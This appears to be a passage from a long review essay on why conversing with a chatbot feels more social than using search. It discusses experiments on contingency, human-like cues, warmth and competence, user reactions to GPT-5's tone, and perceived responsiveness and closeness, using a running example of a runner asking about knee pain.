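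Afterwards, participants rated the site on nine-point scales. Perceived contingency was how much the site's responses seemed to depend on what they had done before. Perceived dialogue included statements such as "My interactions with the site felt like a back and forth conversation". Perceived interactivity was a more general rating of two-way communication, and engagement was how absorbed they had been.

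| Version of the site | Contingency | Dialogue | Interactivity | Engagement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No history | 4.92 | 4.15 | 3.49 | 4.32 |
| Last two items | 4.52 | 3.92 | 3.63 | 4.97 |
| Full history | 6.23 | 5.48 | 4.95 | 5.83 |
| Full history and "robot" chat | 6.19 | 5.92 | 6.82 | 5.21 |
| Full history and "assistant" chat | 6.36 | 5.96 | 6.72 | 5.97 |

The full history raised both perceived contingency and the sense of dialogue by about one and a half points over the two-item list. Its advantage over the site with no history was nearly as large but not statistically significant. The two-item list did no better than no list, and Sundar and colleagues suggest that it led people to expect a record that the site then didn't provide. The list may also have gone largely unnoticed. When asked whether the site remembered their actions, people with the two-item list averaged 4.82, close to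 the 4.39 for people with no history, while people with the full history averaged 7.86.

Adding the chat raised perceived interactivity by almost two points, but it left contingency nearly unchanged and did not significantly increase dialogue or engagement. On these measures, a list of the participant's clicks did about as well as five to ten minutes of live conversation with a person. People rated Alex as somewhat more human-like when they thought Alex was human (6.61 against 5.25), but the label hardly changed their ratings of the site's contingency, interactivity and dialogue.

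Sundar and colleagues also found a statistical path from the richer versions of the site to perceived contingency, then to engagement, and then to a better opinion of the site. This fits the theory that contingency draws people in. But participants gave all these ratings in one questionnaire after the task, so someone who liked the site may have rated it highly on every measure. Also, according to the paper's text, both the full history and the "assistant" chat produced more engagement than the site with no history, but the significance markings in the published table support this only for the chat.

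Chat may still add something that this experiment missed. Most of the 11 contingency questions were about "the website", and two were specifically about browsing and searching history, which the list showed on the screen. A participant could have felt that Alex was listening closely and still have had no reason to rate the website's use of that history any higher. Two of the five dialogue statements were about speed and efficiency, which don't require a partner. The groups had only 20 to 24 people each. Going by the reported standard errors, the true effect of the "assistant" chat on dialogue could be anything from a slight decrease to an increase of about a point and a half. Every participant who had the chat also had the full history, so the experiment could not measure the effect of chat without it.

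A safer conclusion is that a chat box makes a site seem more interactive but doesn't necessarily make people feel that the site is taking account of them. The experiment also gives a reason to distinguish contingency from a sense of company. Few people would describe a list of recently viewed films as somebody to talk to, even if it records their clicks accurately. A sense of company may require contingency, but contingency alone may not be enough to produce it.

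### From a script to a language model

The finding that chat added no contingency probably doesn't carry over to language-model chatbots. The person playing Alex greeted everyone with the same words, asked the same questions about genre and purpose, and kept to the categories that the site already offered. Sundar and colleagues restricted the chat this way to study features of the interface without interference from the content of the messages, but this also removed much of what makes a conversation contingent. A current chatbot can respond to any detail that the runner mentions, including one that no scriptwriter would have foreseen.

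Sundar seems to see ChatGPT as highly contingent. In Penn State News' *Q&A*, Sundar compares the system to a butler and calls its conversational quality the main difference from Google, because each message depends on what the user has just typed and on what came before. But Sundar adds that the answers are often generic and that users often don't realise this. People who ask a specific question tend to assume that the answer is specific too. Users can therefore perceive a reply as more contingent than it is. For example, a runner who asks about knee pain may read a paragraph that would suit almost any runner as if it were about them, because it came in response to their question.

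Chatbots allow a cleaner experiment because the software sends the transcript to the model with each message. Researchers could give half the participants a version that sends only the latest message. The model, the wording and the chat window would stay the same, but the half-marathon question would get a general answer about half marathons. If the social feeling depends on replies that take earlier messages into account, it should drop sharply in this group. The answers would also become less useful, so the researchers would need some tasks in which earlier messages affect how the reply refers to the user but not how good the advice is.

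### The same content in a different form

Other experiments have kept the content almost constant and changed how a system delivers or acknowledges it. Sundar, Brown and Kalyanaraman (1999), in *Reactivity vs. interactivity*, gave 60 people one of three versions of a political candidate's website with similar content and layout. In a 2003 article on such a site, the least contingent version put everything on one long page, and the others put it behind one or two further layers of links, so that what people read depended on what they had clicked. In the 1999 experiment, people rated each more contingent version as more interactive. However, they found the candidate most appealing and most caring in the middle version. They also agreed more with the candidate's policies in that version, but not in the most contingent one. The most contingent version may have done worse on these measures because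 the extra clicks became a nuisance.

Clicking through layers involves little contingency, and an experiment with an online camera shop came closer to conversation. Participants used a live chat to help them choose a digital camera as a birthday present for a friend. According to Penn State, the high-interactivity version differed from the low-interactivity one only in repeating part of what the participant had just written. A human typed the replies in every case. *Humanizing chatbots* (Go and Sundar, 2019) reports that high interactivity made up for the impersonal impression left by a chatbot with few human-like visual features. The effect is striking for so small a change, but one would expect it from the directory-enquiries calls, where repeating the number was the normal way to confirm it.

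Questionnaires are another way to hold content fixed. A physiotherapy clinic could ask the runner the same ten questions in a web form or one at a time in a chat window. If the chat moves on to the next question whatever the runner answers, it looks like a conversation but is no more contingent on the answers than the form is. Any difference in how the two feel would then have to come from the layout and pacing. If the chat were changed to use the runner's answers, any further difference would point to contingency as the cause.

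*Comparing How a Chatbot References User Utterances from Previous Chatting Sessions* (Cox, Lee and Ooi, 2023) summarises two experiments with differing results on how relevant replies affect what people tell a chatbot. Xiao and colleagues found that people gave better answers to interviewing chatbots that used several AI techniques, including more relevant replies. In Schuetzler and colleagues' experiment, chatbots made small talk and then asked everyone the same health questions. People disclosed less to the chatbot whose small talk had been more relevant. Perhaps it felt more like talking to a person, so they became more careful about embarrassing topics. If so, holding back was also a social response. But Tsai and colleagues found that people were more willing to disclose embarrassing sexual behaviour to a human than to a chatbot, so feeling that someone is there can't always make people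 disclose less.

### Chatbots that remember last week

Cox and colleagues tested contingency across sessions in their own experiment. Once a week for three weeks, 169 people, mostly young adults in Singapore, talked with a chatbot about flossing. The chatbot ran in Qualtrics, an online survey program, and asked everyone the same questions. All versions reacted to answers within a session, for example by praising someone who had flossed five days that week. They differed in how they referred to the previous week's conversation. One mentioned it only in general terms, another quoted the participant's words, and a third paraphrased them. On Rafaeli's scale, the experiment roughly compares a reactive chatbot with two that are more fully interactive.

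By the third week, participants rated both bots that recalled their answers as more engaged in the discussion and more intelligent than the one that didn't. The paraphrasing bot scored highest on engagement, but its lead over the quoting bot was not statistically significant. Memory did not make people more eager to keep using the chatbot or lead them to write longer answers.

Interviews with 15 of the participants help explain the ratings. One compared the paraphrasing bot to a friend who remembers something from the last meeting, and said it didn't feel like "shouting into the abyss". A participant who had the general version noticed that the bot referred to its own question but never to the reply, and felt that "whatever answer I put down doesn't really matter". The quoting bot also struck one person as impersonal, because it "felt like a survey" and seemed to be copying and pasting. People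 normally repeat someone's words to confirm them in the moment, but doing so a week later may seem more like reading from a file.

Memory also made some people uneasy. One interviewee's first reaction to the paraphrasing bot was "oh shit, they record everything", but the worry soon passed because the subject was only dental hygiene. Another interviewee found the quoting bot's memory "a little unnerving". In the survey, people with the quoting bot were more worried than those with the general version that it was collecting too much personal information. This was the only clear difference among six privacy questions, and it would not remain statistically significant after a standard correction for testing all six. Average concern was low in every group. One participant preferred quotation, though, because a paraphrase would have meant that the system was processing the message and not just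 storing it.

The media typology Jensen describes helps explain the unease people can feel when a chatbot recalls something they said earlier. It includes a category called "registration" for systems that collect and use information about their users. A chatbot that remembers what users say fits both this category and conversation, and mentioning a remembered detail draws attention to both. Search engines can keep records too, but their results rarely mention the user's earlier searches.

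The flossing bot recalled only answers to questions it had asked, and it picked its paraphrases from a set the researchers had written in advance. A current chatbot with memory can bring up the runner's knee months later in a conversation about holiday plans, in wording it generates on the spot. This could feel more like being known by someone, but also more intrusive, because the runner might not expect a remark about running there. When Cox and colleagues described all three versions to the 15 interviewees, all of them ranked the bot with no specific memory last. Ten preferred the paraphrases and five preferred the quotations. Some of those five said they saw a chatbot as a tool and trusted their own words more than the chatbot's.

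## Human-like wording, pace and persona

Two replies can reflect what the runner typed equally well and still sound very different. One might open with "Hey, sorry to hear about your knee!" and the other with "The probable cause is irritation around the kneecap." Designers can choose this wording, and they can also give the chatbot a name, a picture or a pause before it answers. Each of these is a social cue, a feature of a system that resembles something people do.

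### Kinds of cue

Researchers have drawn up several overlapping lists of these cues. *Not What, But How* (Pawar, Masud and colleagues, 2026) starts from a list of 13 cues in four groups: internal states, embodiment, relationship-building and claims to personhood. *CompanionSim* (Anthis, Díaz and Shelby, 2026) uses 13 "companionship behaviours", five of which are grades of validation taken from clinical psychology. Both lists cover what the words express, but a text chatbot can also give cues through its style, its timing and whatever surrounds the text.

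| Kind of cue | How it might appear in the knee conversation |
|---|---|
| Self-reference | "I think", "I'd suggest" |
| Claims to feelings or wishes | "I'm a bit worried about that knee" |
| Claims to a body, a past or a family | "I had this before my first half marathon" |
| Sympathy and validation | "That must be frustrating", "Most runners would worry about this" |
| Claims to a relationship | "We'll get you to the start line, my friend" |
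| Informality | Contractions, slang, emojis, the odd typing error |
| Persona | A name, a picture, a job such as "running coach" |
| Varied pace | A pause before a hard question, replies of uneven length |

In the first message, the runner asked whether to stop running. A reply with almost none of these cues could be: "The probable cause is irritation around the kneecap, which often hurts on stairs. Stopping completely is usually unnecessary. Halving the weekly distance for two weeks and avoiding downhill routes should help. More specific advice requires the exact location of the pain and any recent change in training."

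With human-like cues, the answer could become: "Hey, sorry to hear about your knee! That must be frustrating, and it's sensible of you to ask now. I think it's probably irritation around the kneecap, which often hurts on stairs. You don't usually have to stop completely. I'd halve your weekly distance for two weeks and avoid downhill routes. Where exactly does it hurt, and has your training changed lately? 🙂"

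Both versions give the same advice and ask for the same two details, but the second is about a third longer, and nearly all the extra words are greeting, sympathy and praise. A reader who likes or dislikes it may be reacting to its length. The cues also tend to occur together, since a writer who adds "Hey" will probably add "I'd" as well, so it is hard to attribute an effect to any one of them.

Some of these cues also make false claims about the chatbot. It can say "I'd halve your distance" without seriously claiming anything about itself, but "I had this before my first half marathon" is false because it has never run a race.

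### What users in ten countries noticed

In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Robin Schimmelpfennig and three co-authors at Google Research report two experiments in which people talked with a chatbot. In the first, 1,100 participants in ten countries chatted with GPT-4o, OpenAI's 2024 model, for four to five minutes in a national language about everyday matters such as food and cooking. About 68% then rated it somewhat or completely human-like, and 25% rated it machine-like. The researchers had given the chatbot hidden instructions to be friendly and engaging, so it was already giving plenty of human-like cues, and the experiment included no plainer version for comparison.

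Participants also described in their own words what had made them feel that they were or were not talking to a human. They most often mentioned the flow of the conversation (32.1%), followed by the chatbot's grasp of their perspective (24.4%), its response speed (22.5%) and its authenticity (18.4%). Only 8.8% mentioned intelligence and 5.5% empathy. Flow and grasp of perspective have more to do with how well replies fit what the user has typed than with pronouns or emojis, which supports the idea that contingency matters. Grasp of perspective is also close to perceived responsiveness, the feeling that a partner understands, accepts and cares about what one has said.

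These percentages combine mentions for and against. The 22.5% includes both participants who thought the replies came too fast for a person and those who thought the pace was natural. The counts are also rough, because a language model sorted the answers into 38 categories and matched human labels only moderately well (an F1 score of 0.53, where 1 would be perfect). Two human raters had also agreed poorly with each other. The order of the top three could easily be wrong.

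Fewer than 0.5% of participants mentioned consciousness, although 75% had rated the chatbot as conscious on a questionnaire that included the word. Errors in sorting the answers probably don't explain so large a gap. People in a friendly mood may agree with most compliments, since 90% also rated the chatbot intelligent and 78% empathetic. Some may have taken "conscious" to mean attentive. Others may have believed the chatbot was conscious but found the conversation human-like for other reasons. A rating of "conscious" on this questionnaire is therefore doubtful evidence of mind attribution, the judgement that something can think or feel.

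In the ten-country study, how much people used AI in general made no significant difference to how human-like they found the chatbot. In the survey by Yazan and colleagues, however, daily users of ChatGPT found it more human-like than lighter users did. Those respondents were rating a product they already used, while people in the ten-country study were rating a short conversation they had just had. Frequent use may therefore change how people see their own chatbot without changing how they react to an unfamiliar one.

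Ratings of human-likeness differed widely between countries, averaging 3.98 out of five in Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil, and 3.29 in the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues formed these two groups after looking at the scores, which tends to exaggerate the gap. Ratings rose with a country's cultural distance from the United States, but with only ten countries the correlation (0.52) was not statistically significant. People in some countries also use the upper end of rating scales more readily, whatever the question, which may explain some of the gap.

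### Making the same chatbot more human-like

In the second experiment, the researchers built four versions of the chatbot by switching two sets of cues on or off. The 2,400 participants, 400 in each of the United States, Germany, Japan, India, Egypt and Brazil, all knew that they were talking to a language model.

The design bundle made the chatbot use informal language and emojis, vary the speed and length of its replies, and appear with a human emoji and a name, "Alex" or a local equivalent. Without this bundle, the chatbot had a robot emoji and its replies were quick, even and neutral. The sociability bundle replaced a factual, task-oriented manner with warmth, empathy, social follow-up questions and adaptation to the user's style.

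Both bundles together raised perceived human-likeness by 0.386 points on the five-point scale. The design bundle alone raised it by 0.21 and the sociability bundle alone by 0.18, so the combined effect is roughly the sum of the two. The changes had no significant effect on how intelligent, competent or conscious people thought the chatbot was. The combined increase is clear but modest. It is a little over half the gap between the two groups of countries in the first experiment, so where a user lives may matter more than a fairly thorough redesign. Every version replied in sentences and took earlier messages into account, so the experiment did not test the effects of either.

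Human-like design did not increase trust overall, either in participants' own ratings or in a game the researchers used to measure it. Each participant had 100 points, worth real money, and could send any number of them to the chatbot. The researchers tripled the points sent, and the chatbot then decided how many to return. Participants sent practically the same amount to the most human-like version as to the least human-like one (p = 0.97). The ratings are better evidence than the game, because the game's instructions described the chatbot as wanting to maximise its own points. Even someone who had found it charming in a conversation about cooking had little reason to expect it to share, so the game is a poor guide to whether someone would believe its advice about a knee problem.

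Engagement rose, but the paper is inconsistent about how it was measured. The measure is the average number of messages in the text, the average length of messages in the caption of the matching chart, and both in the methods. Length seems more likely, because Schimmelpfennig and colleagues attribute the result to users writing more when the chatbot does. The number of messages would also be an odd measure in a chat of fixed duration, since a chatbot that pauses before replying leaves time for fewer messages. If the result is about length, it may be a social response, as people often match the style of whoever they are writing to, but longer replies also give them more to answer.

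The effects differed between countries, which the overall averages do not show. In Brazil, human-like design made people more inclined to use the chatbot again, to see it as a potential friend and to report trusting it. In Japan, the design bundle without the sociability bundle lowered all three. This result runs against the suggestion in the paper's introduction that Japanese traditions of attributing spirit to objects might make people there more open to human-like AI. One possible reason is that Japanese grammar marks politeness, and casual language from a stranger can sound rude if it isn't also warm.

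These national results are exploratory. Each version had only about 100 users per country, and the researchers looked at several outcomes in six countries, so some statistically significant differences would turn up by chance. The contrast between Brazil and Japan is a good reason to distrust results from a single country, but it needs to be replicated before anyone designs a chatbot around it.

### The speed of a reply

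More than a fifth of the participants mentioned response speed unprompted, but the second experiment can't isolate its effect because it combined varied speed with emojis and the name. A fast reply can make a chatbot seem less human, since nobody could read the runner's message and type 60 words of advice in two seconds. A results page appears just as quickly, but people have no reason to compare it with a person typing.

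People may not want a chatbot to reply at a pace that seems human. OpenAI shortened the default thinking time of one of its models in January 2026 after observing that users preferred faster responses, according to its *Model Release Notes*. Those users were probably waiting for answers to practical questions. A runner in a hurry would presumably choose the instant reply too, even if a slower one felt more like a coach considering the problem.

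Researchers could measure the effect of pace by sending identical text after one second, after ten seconds, or after a delay that depends on how difficult the question is. The last version would be the most interesting, because a longer pause before answering a harder question could look like thought. Researchers would need to ask participants about human-likeness and annoyance separately.

### Warmth, competence and empathy

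In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (April 2026) tested the separate effects of sociability cues. They recruited 115 people, mostly young adults in Los Angeles, to use chatbots based on Google's Gemini 2.0. For about half of them, hidden instructions set the chatbot's warmth and competence to minimal, medium or maximal. For the rest, the instructions set its cognitive empathy (working out another's point of view) and affective empathy (sharing another's feelings). Each participant tried all nine combinations of their two traits, rating each on seven-point scales after two exchanges.

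Warmth made the chatbot seem more human-like, but competence did not. Raising warmth from minimal to medium increased the chatbot's human-likeness rating by about one point. Raising it from medium to maximal added only another 0.3, which was not statistically significant, even though participants rated the maximal version a full point warmer than the medium one. This suggests that a chatbot benefits mainly from not being cold, and that users may react about as well to one line of sympathy as to three.

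The pattern was nearly reversed for trust. Maximal competence raised trust by 2.3 points over minimal competence, while maximal warmth raised it by only 0.6. A runner might therefore find a friendly chatbot human-like but still judge whether to believe it by the quality of its advice. This fits Google's ten-country study, in which participants found the human-like versions no more competent than the plain ones and trusted them no more.

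Both kinds of empathy raised human-likeness ratings by between a third and half a point, but only cognitive empathy raised trust. The distinction between the two kinds is shaky, because the instructions for affective empathy raised participants' ratings of how well the chatbot took their perspective at least as much as the instructions for cognitive empathy did. The affective instructions may have made the chatbot sound sympathetic, and the cognitive ones may have made its answers more relevant, without producing two separate traits.

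The topic also mattered. People who discussed relationships or a healthy lifestyle rated the chatbot about 0.7 points more human-like than people who discussed biology or American history did. A personal question invites a more personal answer, and the person asking is likely to care more about it. The runner's question about their knee falls in between because it is medical but concerns a race they care about.

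As a share of the scale's length, the effect of warmth was about twice that of the combined redesign in the ten-country study. This is probably partly because the same people used both the cold and friendly versions, and someone who has just used a cold version will notice a friendly one. Participants in the ten-country study saw only one version and could compare it only with their general experience. The effect appeared within two exchanges, so friendly wording seems to work quickly, while contingency needs a few turns to build up.

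Kadambi and colleagues found no significant effect of competence on human-likeness and no significant interaction between warmth and competence (p = 0.154). These results don't support their statements that warmth without competence reduced human-likeness and that the most human-like chatbots were both capable and kind.

### Preferences for less human-like text

In the ten-country study, 80% of people said they would like future AI systems to be "more" or "much more" human-like than the one they had just used. But when people choose between actual replies, they often pick the less human-like one.

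Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025), in *HumT DumT*, measured human-like tone with an older language model, GPT-2. They had it compute how probable a text is after "He said" or "She said", and how probable it is after "It said". The score is the logarithm of the first probability divided by the second:

score = log [ P("he/she said" + text) / P("it said" + text) ]

A greeting such as "Hello!" scores above zero, because people usually say it, and a line of computer code scores below zero. The researchers scored replies in five datasets that record which of several replies to the same prompt raters preferred. In all five, the preferred replies were less human-like on average. The largest gap, about 4%, was in a dataset with participants from 75 countries. Among greetings, the preferred replies were slightly more human-like, but the difference was not significant.

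The collections compare replies from different models, and those replies differ in more than tone. In one example, a user asks how to make some code asynchronous. The rejected reply opens with "No problem, I can help you with that!" and the preferred one goes straight to the available methods. The chatty reply came from a much weaker model, so the rater may have preferred the other for its better programming advice. With hundreds of thousands of examples, even a small link between chattiness and poor answers would be statistically significant.

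In a fairer test, Cheng and colleagues trained a model to write in a less human-like tone and asked people to compare its replies with the original model's. People preferred the less human-like reply for 40% of the prompts and the original for 36%, but the difference was not significant. Some objected to pleasantries that took up space, and one disliked "the AI implying that it's sorry" when it has no feelings. Others found the original friendly and personable. On balance, the evidence is against a general preference for human-like tone, but it doesn't establish a general dislike.

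This is compatible with the 80% who asked for more human-likeness if the two studies mean different things by it. Participants in the ten-country study associated human-likeness above all with flow and being understood. The GPT-2 score reflects pronouns, warmth and informality in the first 300 characters of a single reply. Someone could want a chatbot to follow a conversation better and also to stop writing "Happy to help!"

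Anthis and colleagues found that people slightly disliked companionship behaviours in a chatbot, such as claiming emotions or validating the user. They had a language model write 2,240 conversations between a user and a chatbot, most of which featured one such behaviour. First 628 Americans, then 3,646 people in the United States, the United Kingdom, India and Nigeria, read samples of these conversations and rated the chatbot. In both groups, the behaviours made the chatbot less likable and made readers less willing to rely on it. In the larger group, they even made it seem less human-like. These effects were very small (0.04 to 0.13 in the statistical models), and in the American sample they were significant among women and older people but not among men or the younger half.

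Claiming a relationship reduced a chatbot's likability the most. One simulated chatbot answered a question with "Well, my darling, some believe it fosters critical thinking", and another mentioned a chat with its sister. Plain reminders that the chatbot was an AI also made it less likable to the American readers, so dropping the pretence of being human doesn't necessarily make a chatbot more likable.

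However, the readers weren't taking part in the conversations, and affectionate talk can be embarrassing to overhear. A user who had spent weeks with a chatbot might welcome being called "my darling" where a stranger would wince. The comparison group also contained social behaviour. An automatic check found validation in 57% of the conversations for which the researchers hadn't requested it. The study therefore mostly tested unusually strong cues, which appeared whether or not they suited the subject.

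Ferrario and colleagues summarise a 2025 meta-analysis by Klein, which found that human-like cues had a small positive effect on average across earlier experiments with text chatbots. The effect varied with the type of cue and with how structured the interaction was. One would expect a small average if phrases like "That must be frustrating" help, phrases like "my darling" backfire, and the same emoji pleases one user and irritates another.

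### A butler in front of a search engine

The search engine Ask Jeeves, which opened in 1997, had a persona but offered hardly any conversation. Its site showed a cartoon butler, named after the valet in P. G. Wodehouse's stories, and invited people to type questions in ordinary English. The software tried to match each question to others that editors had already picked pages for. The company dropped the butler in 2006 and renamed the site Ask.com.

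The runner could have asked Jeeves, "Why does my knee hurt after running?" This is a full question to a butler with a name and a face, so the exchange has several features that ordinary search lacks. But Jeeves would have replied with a choice of pages written by other people, and couldn't have followed a correction. The persona also stayed the same whatever the user wrote.

Ask Jeeves had a butler persona but probably didn't feel as social as a chatbot, which suggests that a persona isn't enough. The site's popularity doesn't show how social it felt, because people may have come for the plain-English questions or enjoyed the cartoon as decoration. The MovieHub experiment is better evidence, since describing the assistant as a person hardly changed the sense of dialogue. A persona can also do harm by raising expectations too high, as the polite library prompt did in Brennan's example. A search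 engine presented as a butler can disappoint users in the same way if it can't follow a second remark.

Google's AI Mode is closer to the reverse case, since it takes follow-up questions but has no butler character. A direct test would compare four versions of one search service, with or without a named character and with or without the ability to reply, and would give every participant the same pages. The ten-country study can't separate the effects of character and conversation, because it varied the name "Alex" along with other design features and all its versions could converse.

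### The complaints that GPT-5 was cold

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and made it ChatGPT's default model in place of GPT-4o, changing the chatbot's manner overnight for a very large number of people. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) describes the new model as more accurate and "less effusively agreeable", with fewer unnecessary emojis. The company expected it to feel more like chatting with a helpful, highly educated friend. Many users complained, and OpenAI soon let paying subscribers return to GPT-4o.

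OpenAI's statements suggest that users respond at least partly to a chatbot's manner. According to BGR's *AI Personality Changes* (2025), the company announced in mid-August that it was making GPT-5 warmer because users had found it too formal, and that they would notice small touches such as "Good question". In January 2026, the company said it had restored GPT-4o after some subscribers asked for more time to move their creative work and said they preferred the older model's "conversational style and warmth" (OpenAI, 2026).

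Both models conversed in the same chat window, replied in the first person and had access to the earlier messages, so these users missed something other than conversation itself. They missed it even though the new model did better on OpenAI's tests of accuracy. This is fairly good evidence that a chatbot's manner matters to some people independently of how capable it is.

Complaints that GPT-5 was cold would be better evidence about the effect of a chatbot's manner if only its manner had changed. Willison (2025) reproduces a post in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that a fault in the software that chose between versions of GPT-5 had made the model seem "way dumber" for part of a day. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI tweaks GPT-5 to make it ‘warmer and less annoying’* (2025) reports complaints about shorter answers, slower replies and tighter limits on the number of prompts. A person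 may well call a chatbot cold because its answers are short, slow and poor.

The company's later examples also mix manner and content. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.1* (2025) announced a model that was "warmer by default" and printed its replies beside those of GPT-5. In one test message, someone had spilled coffee before a meeting and felt like an idiot. GPT-5 was sympathetic, opening with "Oof" and an apology, but then recommended a stain remover and a spare top. GPT-5.1 gave only reassurance. In another example, GPT-5.1 answered a request for relaxation tips by calling the user Ron and mentioning how much he had going on lately. A user who found that warm might be responding to being remembered, which is closer to contingency than to tone.

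The people who wanted GPT-4o back were also a small and unusual group. By January 2026 only 0.1% of ChatGPT's users chose it on a given day, or about 100,000 people by Fortune's (2026) estimate, though the figure understates its appeal because most users didn't have the option. One person who wanted it back wrote on X that every model can say "I love you" but "Only GPT‑4o made me feel it". Such attachment to a particular system goes well beyond finding a chatbot pleasant to talk to. Fortune adds that newer models had extra guardrails to discourage such relationships, so these users had lost some of the old model's behavior as well as its way of talking.

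Researchers could now test the effect of conversational style more cleanly using ChatGPT's settings, which let users choose a "Friendly" or "Efficient" (originally "Robot") style without changing the underlying model. Comparing people who chose different styles would reveal little, because those who want company will tend to choose the friendly one. Researchers would have to assign the styles at random, keep answers equal in length, and ask about social presence and usefulness separately after a few weeks.

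## Feeling understood by a machine

A chatbot's reply can address what the runner typed and also sound friendly. In 1988, Harry Reis and Phillip Shaver, psychologists who study close relationships, proposed an explanation of why that combination brings people closer, and it may apply to software too. When one person reveals something personal and another responds, the first feels closer to the second if the response seems understanding, validating and caring. This impression is called perceived responsiveness. Validating someone here means confirming that they are accepted and valued, which doesn't require agreeing with them.

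### From disclosure to closeness

According to Laurenceau, Barrett and Pietromonaco (1998), in *Intimacy as an Interpersonal Process*, Reis and Shaver's model of intimacy gave most weight to how the speaker interprets the reply. If a well-meaning friend misses the point, the speaker won't feel much closer. The model was about people, but it also allows for a reply that seems kind with no kindness behind it.

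To test the model, Laurenceau and colleagues had American students fill in a short form after every social interaction of ten minutes or more. The first study covered 1,494 two-person interactions over a week, and the second covered 3,955 over two weeks. Students felt closer to their partner when both had disclosed more. Responsiveness added little in the first study, which measured it only as feeling accepted. In the second, which also asked about feeling understood and cared for, responsiveness predicted closeness slightly better than either person's disclosure did (a standardised coefficient of 0.36, against 0.32 for the partner's disclosure and 0.22 for the student's own). But it explained only part of the link between disclosing and feeling close. And since each student rated everything on the same form, a pleasant interaction could have raised all the scores.

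In the second study, expressing emotions predicted closeness (0.37), but disclosing facts did not (-0.01). The runner has so far told the chatbot only facts, about stairs, a kneecap and weekly distances. On this evidence, sharing them would do little to bring even friends closer.

Students who felt understood also strongly tended to feel accepted (a correlation of 0.81), but feeling cared for was less closely tied to either (0.46 and 0.42). So people can feel understood by someone without feeling equally cared for. This could be how chatbot users usually feel, since they may readily agree that the program interpreted their message correctly and still not believe that it cares.

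### A confession in a chat window and in a search box

Suppose the runner's next message is "I signed up after my divorce and I'm scared I'll have nothing if I can't run it." This is an emotional disclosure, the first step in the model. The chatbot might reply that the fear makes sense because the race has come to stand for getting through the year, that a postponed race wouldn't undo months of training, and that it can help to plan for either outcome. The remark about the year looks like understanding because it goes beyond repeating the message. Saying that the fear makes sense is validation, and the offer of help resembles care. The runner may feel relieved, or may think that the program would say this to anyone.

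The runner can type nearly the same sentence into an ordinary search engine. The results may include a magazine article about running after a divorce and a forum thread by injured runners. These links depend on the runner's words, but none is a response to the runner's fear. The thread may comfort the runner, but its authors wrote it earlier, for other readers, and don't know this runner exists. Search therefore fails at the second step. It sometimes comes closer to responding, as when Google shows a helpline number above the results for queries about suicide, but everyone who types such a query sees much the same message.

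People reveal private matters to search engines too, so willingness to do so doesn't distinguish chatbots from search. In August 2006, the internet company AOL published about 20 million queries that about 650,000 users had typed over three months, with numbers in place of their names. The New York Times traced one of the numbers to a widow in Georgia, whose queries included "numb fingers" and "60 single men". Another user typed long, sentence-like queries about her marriage and an affair.

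People may be this open partly because a machine seems unlikely to think badly of them. In *Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines*, Raveendhran and Foulk (2026) ran six studies with 3,341 American adults on support after small social injuries, such as a rude remark. In the first three, people were less afraid of negative judgement when the support came from AI rather than a human, and this partly explained why they felt better afterwards. A search box is presumably at least as safe, since it doesn't reply.

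A search query arguably isn't a disclosure in Reis and Shaver's sense. People usually type it to find a page, and "60 single men" reveals something personal only to someone who reads the log. Search and chatbots may therefore differ in what people disclose, even before any reply. The ChatGPT users in the nutrition diaries, for instance, may have opened with more personal queries because they expected the reply to use what they disclosed. If so, the prospect of a response affects what people reveal as well as how they feel afterwards.

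### A warm chatbot and deep questions

Alessia Telari, Alessandro Gabbiadini and Paolo Riva tested the model directly on chatbots in two experiments, which Dolan (2026) describes in *Psychologists pinpoint the conversational mechanisms that help humans bond with AI*. In the first, 163 people in Italy chatted with a chatbot for eight minutes about anything they liked. Hidden instructions made one version of the chatbot warm and empathetic and another factual and task-oriented, with no emotional language. A third version kept its default settings.

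Participants then rated the chatbot's empathy and its capacity to think and feel, along with their own satisfaction and sense of closeness. The warm version scored significantly higher than the other two on almost every measure, and people also reported a greater sense of belonging after using it. The default version did about as well as the factual one, so conversation alone was not enough to produce the effect. Telari points out that current chatbots may be warmer by default.

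The second experiment, with 158 people, varied what the chatbot asked as well as how it replied. Some participants got small-talk questions and others got personal ones, adapted from an exercise that psychologists use to make strangers feel close. The replies were either warm or factual. Warm replies again produced more closeness than factual ones, whichever questions the chatbot asked. Personal questions helped only indirectly. They led people to disclose more, people who disclosed more found the chatbot more responsive, and people who found it more responsive felt more connected to it. Reis and Shaver's model describes the same sequence. Dolan gives the direction of these effects but not their size.

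The evidence for the last links in that chain is weaker than for the first. The researchers controlled which questions each person got, but they only measured how responsive the chatbot seemed, and people who like a chatbot will probably call it responsive and say they feel close to it. The warm instructions also changed several things at once. A chatbot that writes "That sounds really hard" may seem caring without showing that it has understood anything, since the phrase fits almost any complaint.

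Researchers could separate the two by giving the runner one of two replies. One would be warm and vague: "I'm so sorry, that sounds really tough, and I'm here for you." The other would be precise and cool: "The race marks the end of a difficult year, so missing it would feel like more than missing a race." If feeling understood matters most, the second reply should do better. The first relies almost entirely on friendly wording, and the second on contingency. Perceived responsiveness usually needs both, so neither the film-search experiment nor the experiments on warmth could measure it well.

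### Closeness to a partner who wasn't listening

People can also feel closer to a partner who doesn't respond to them at all. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (2026), Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues had 492 students in Germany spend about 15 minutes exchanging written answers with what seemed to be a live partner. Participants answered eight questions, either small talk or "deep talk" about subjects like their most treasured memory. After each answer, they read the partner's answer to the same question.

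All the partners' answers had been written in advance. Six students had written some of them in a laboratory, and PaLM 2, a Google model that was already dated in early 2024, had written the others while playing six fictional students. The software added pauses to make the exchange seem live. At the end, participants rated closeness by choosing one of nine pictures of two circles, which ranged from separate to almost completely overlapping.

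When participants believed that every partner was human, they felt closer after deep talk to the AI characters (4.48) than to the real students (3.85). After small talk, the real students scored higher (4.33 against 3.82), but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Kleinert and colleagues attribute the deep-talk result to the AI's greater openness, because its answers contained more words about the self, emotions and other people. This is plausible, but the study used only six sets of answers from the AI and six from real students, and the AI characters may have been more likeable for some other reason. How much participants themselves disclosed was not significantly related to how close they felt, although Kleinert and colleagues write in their discussion that it was.

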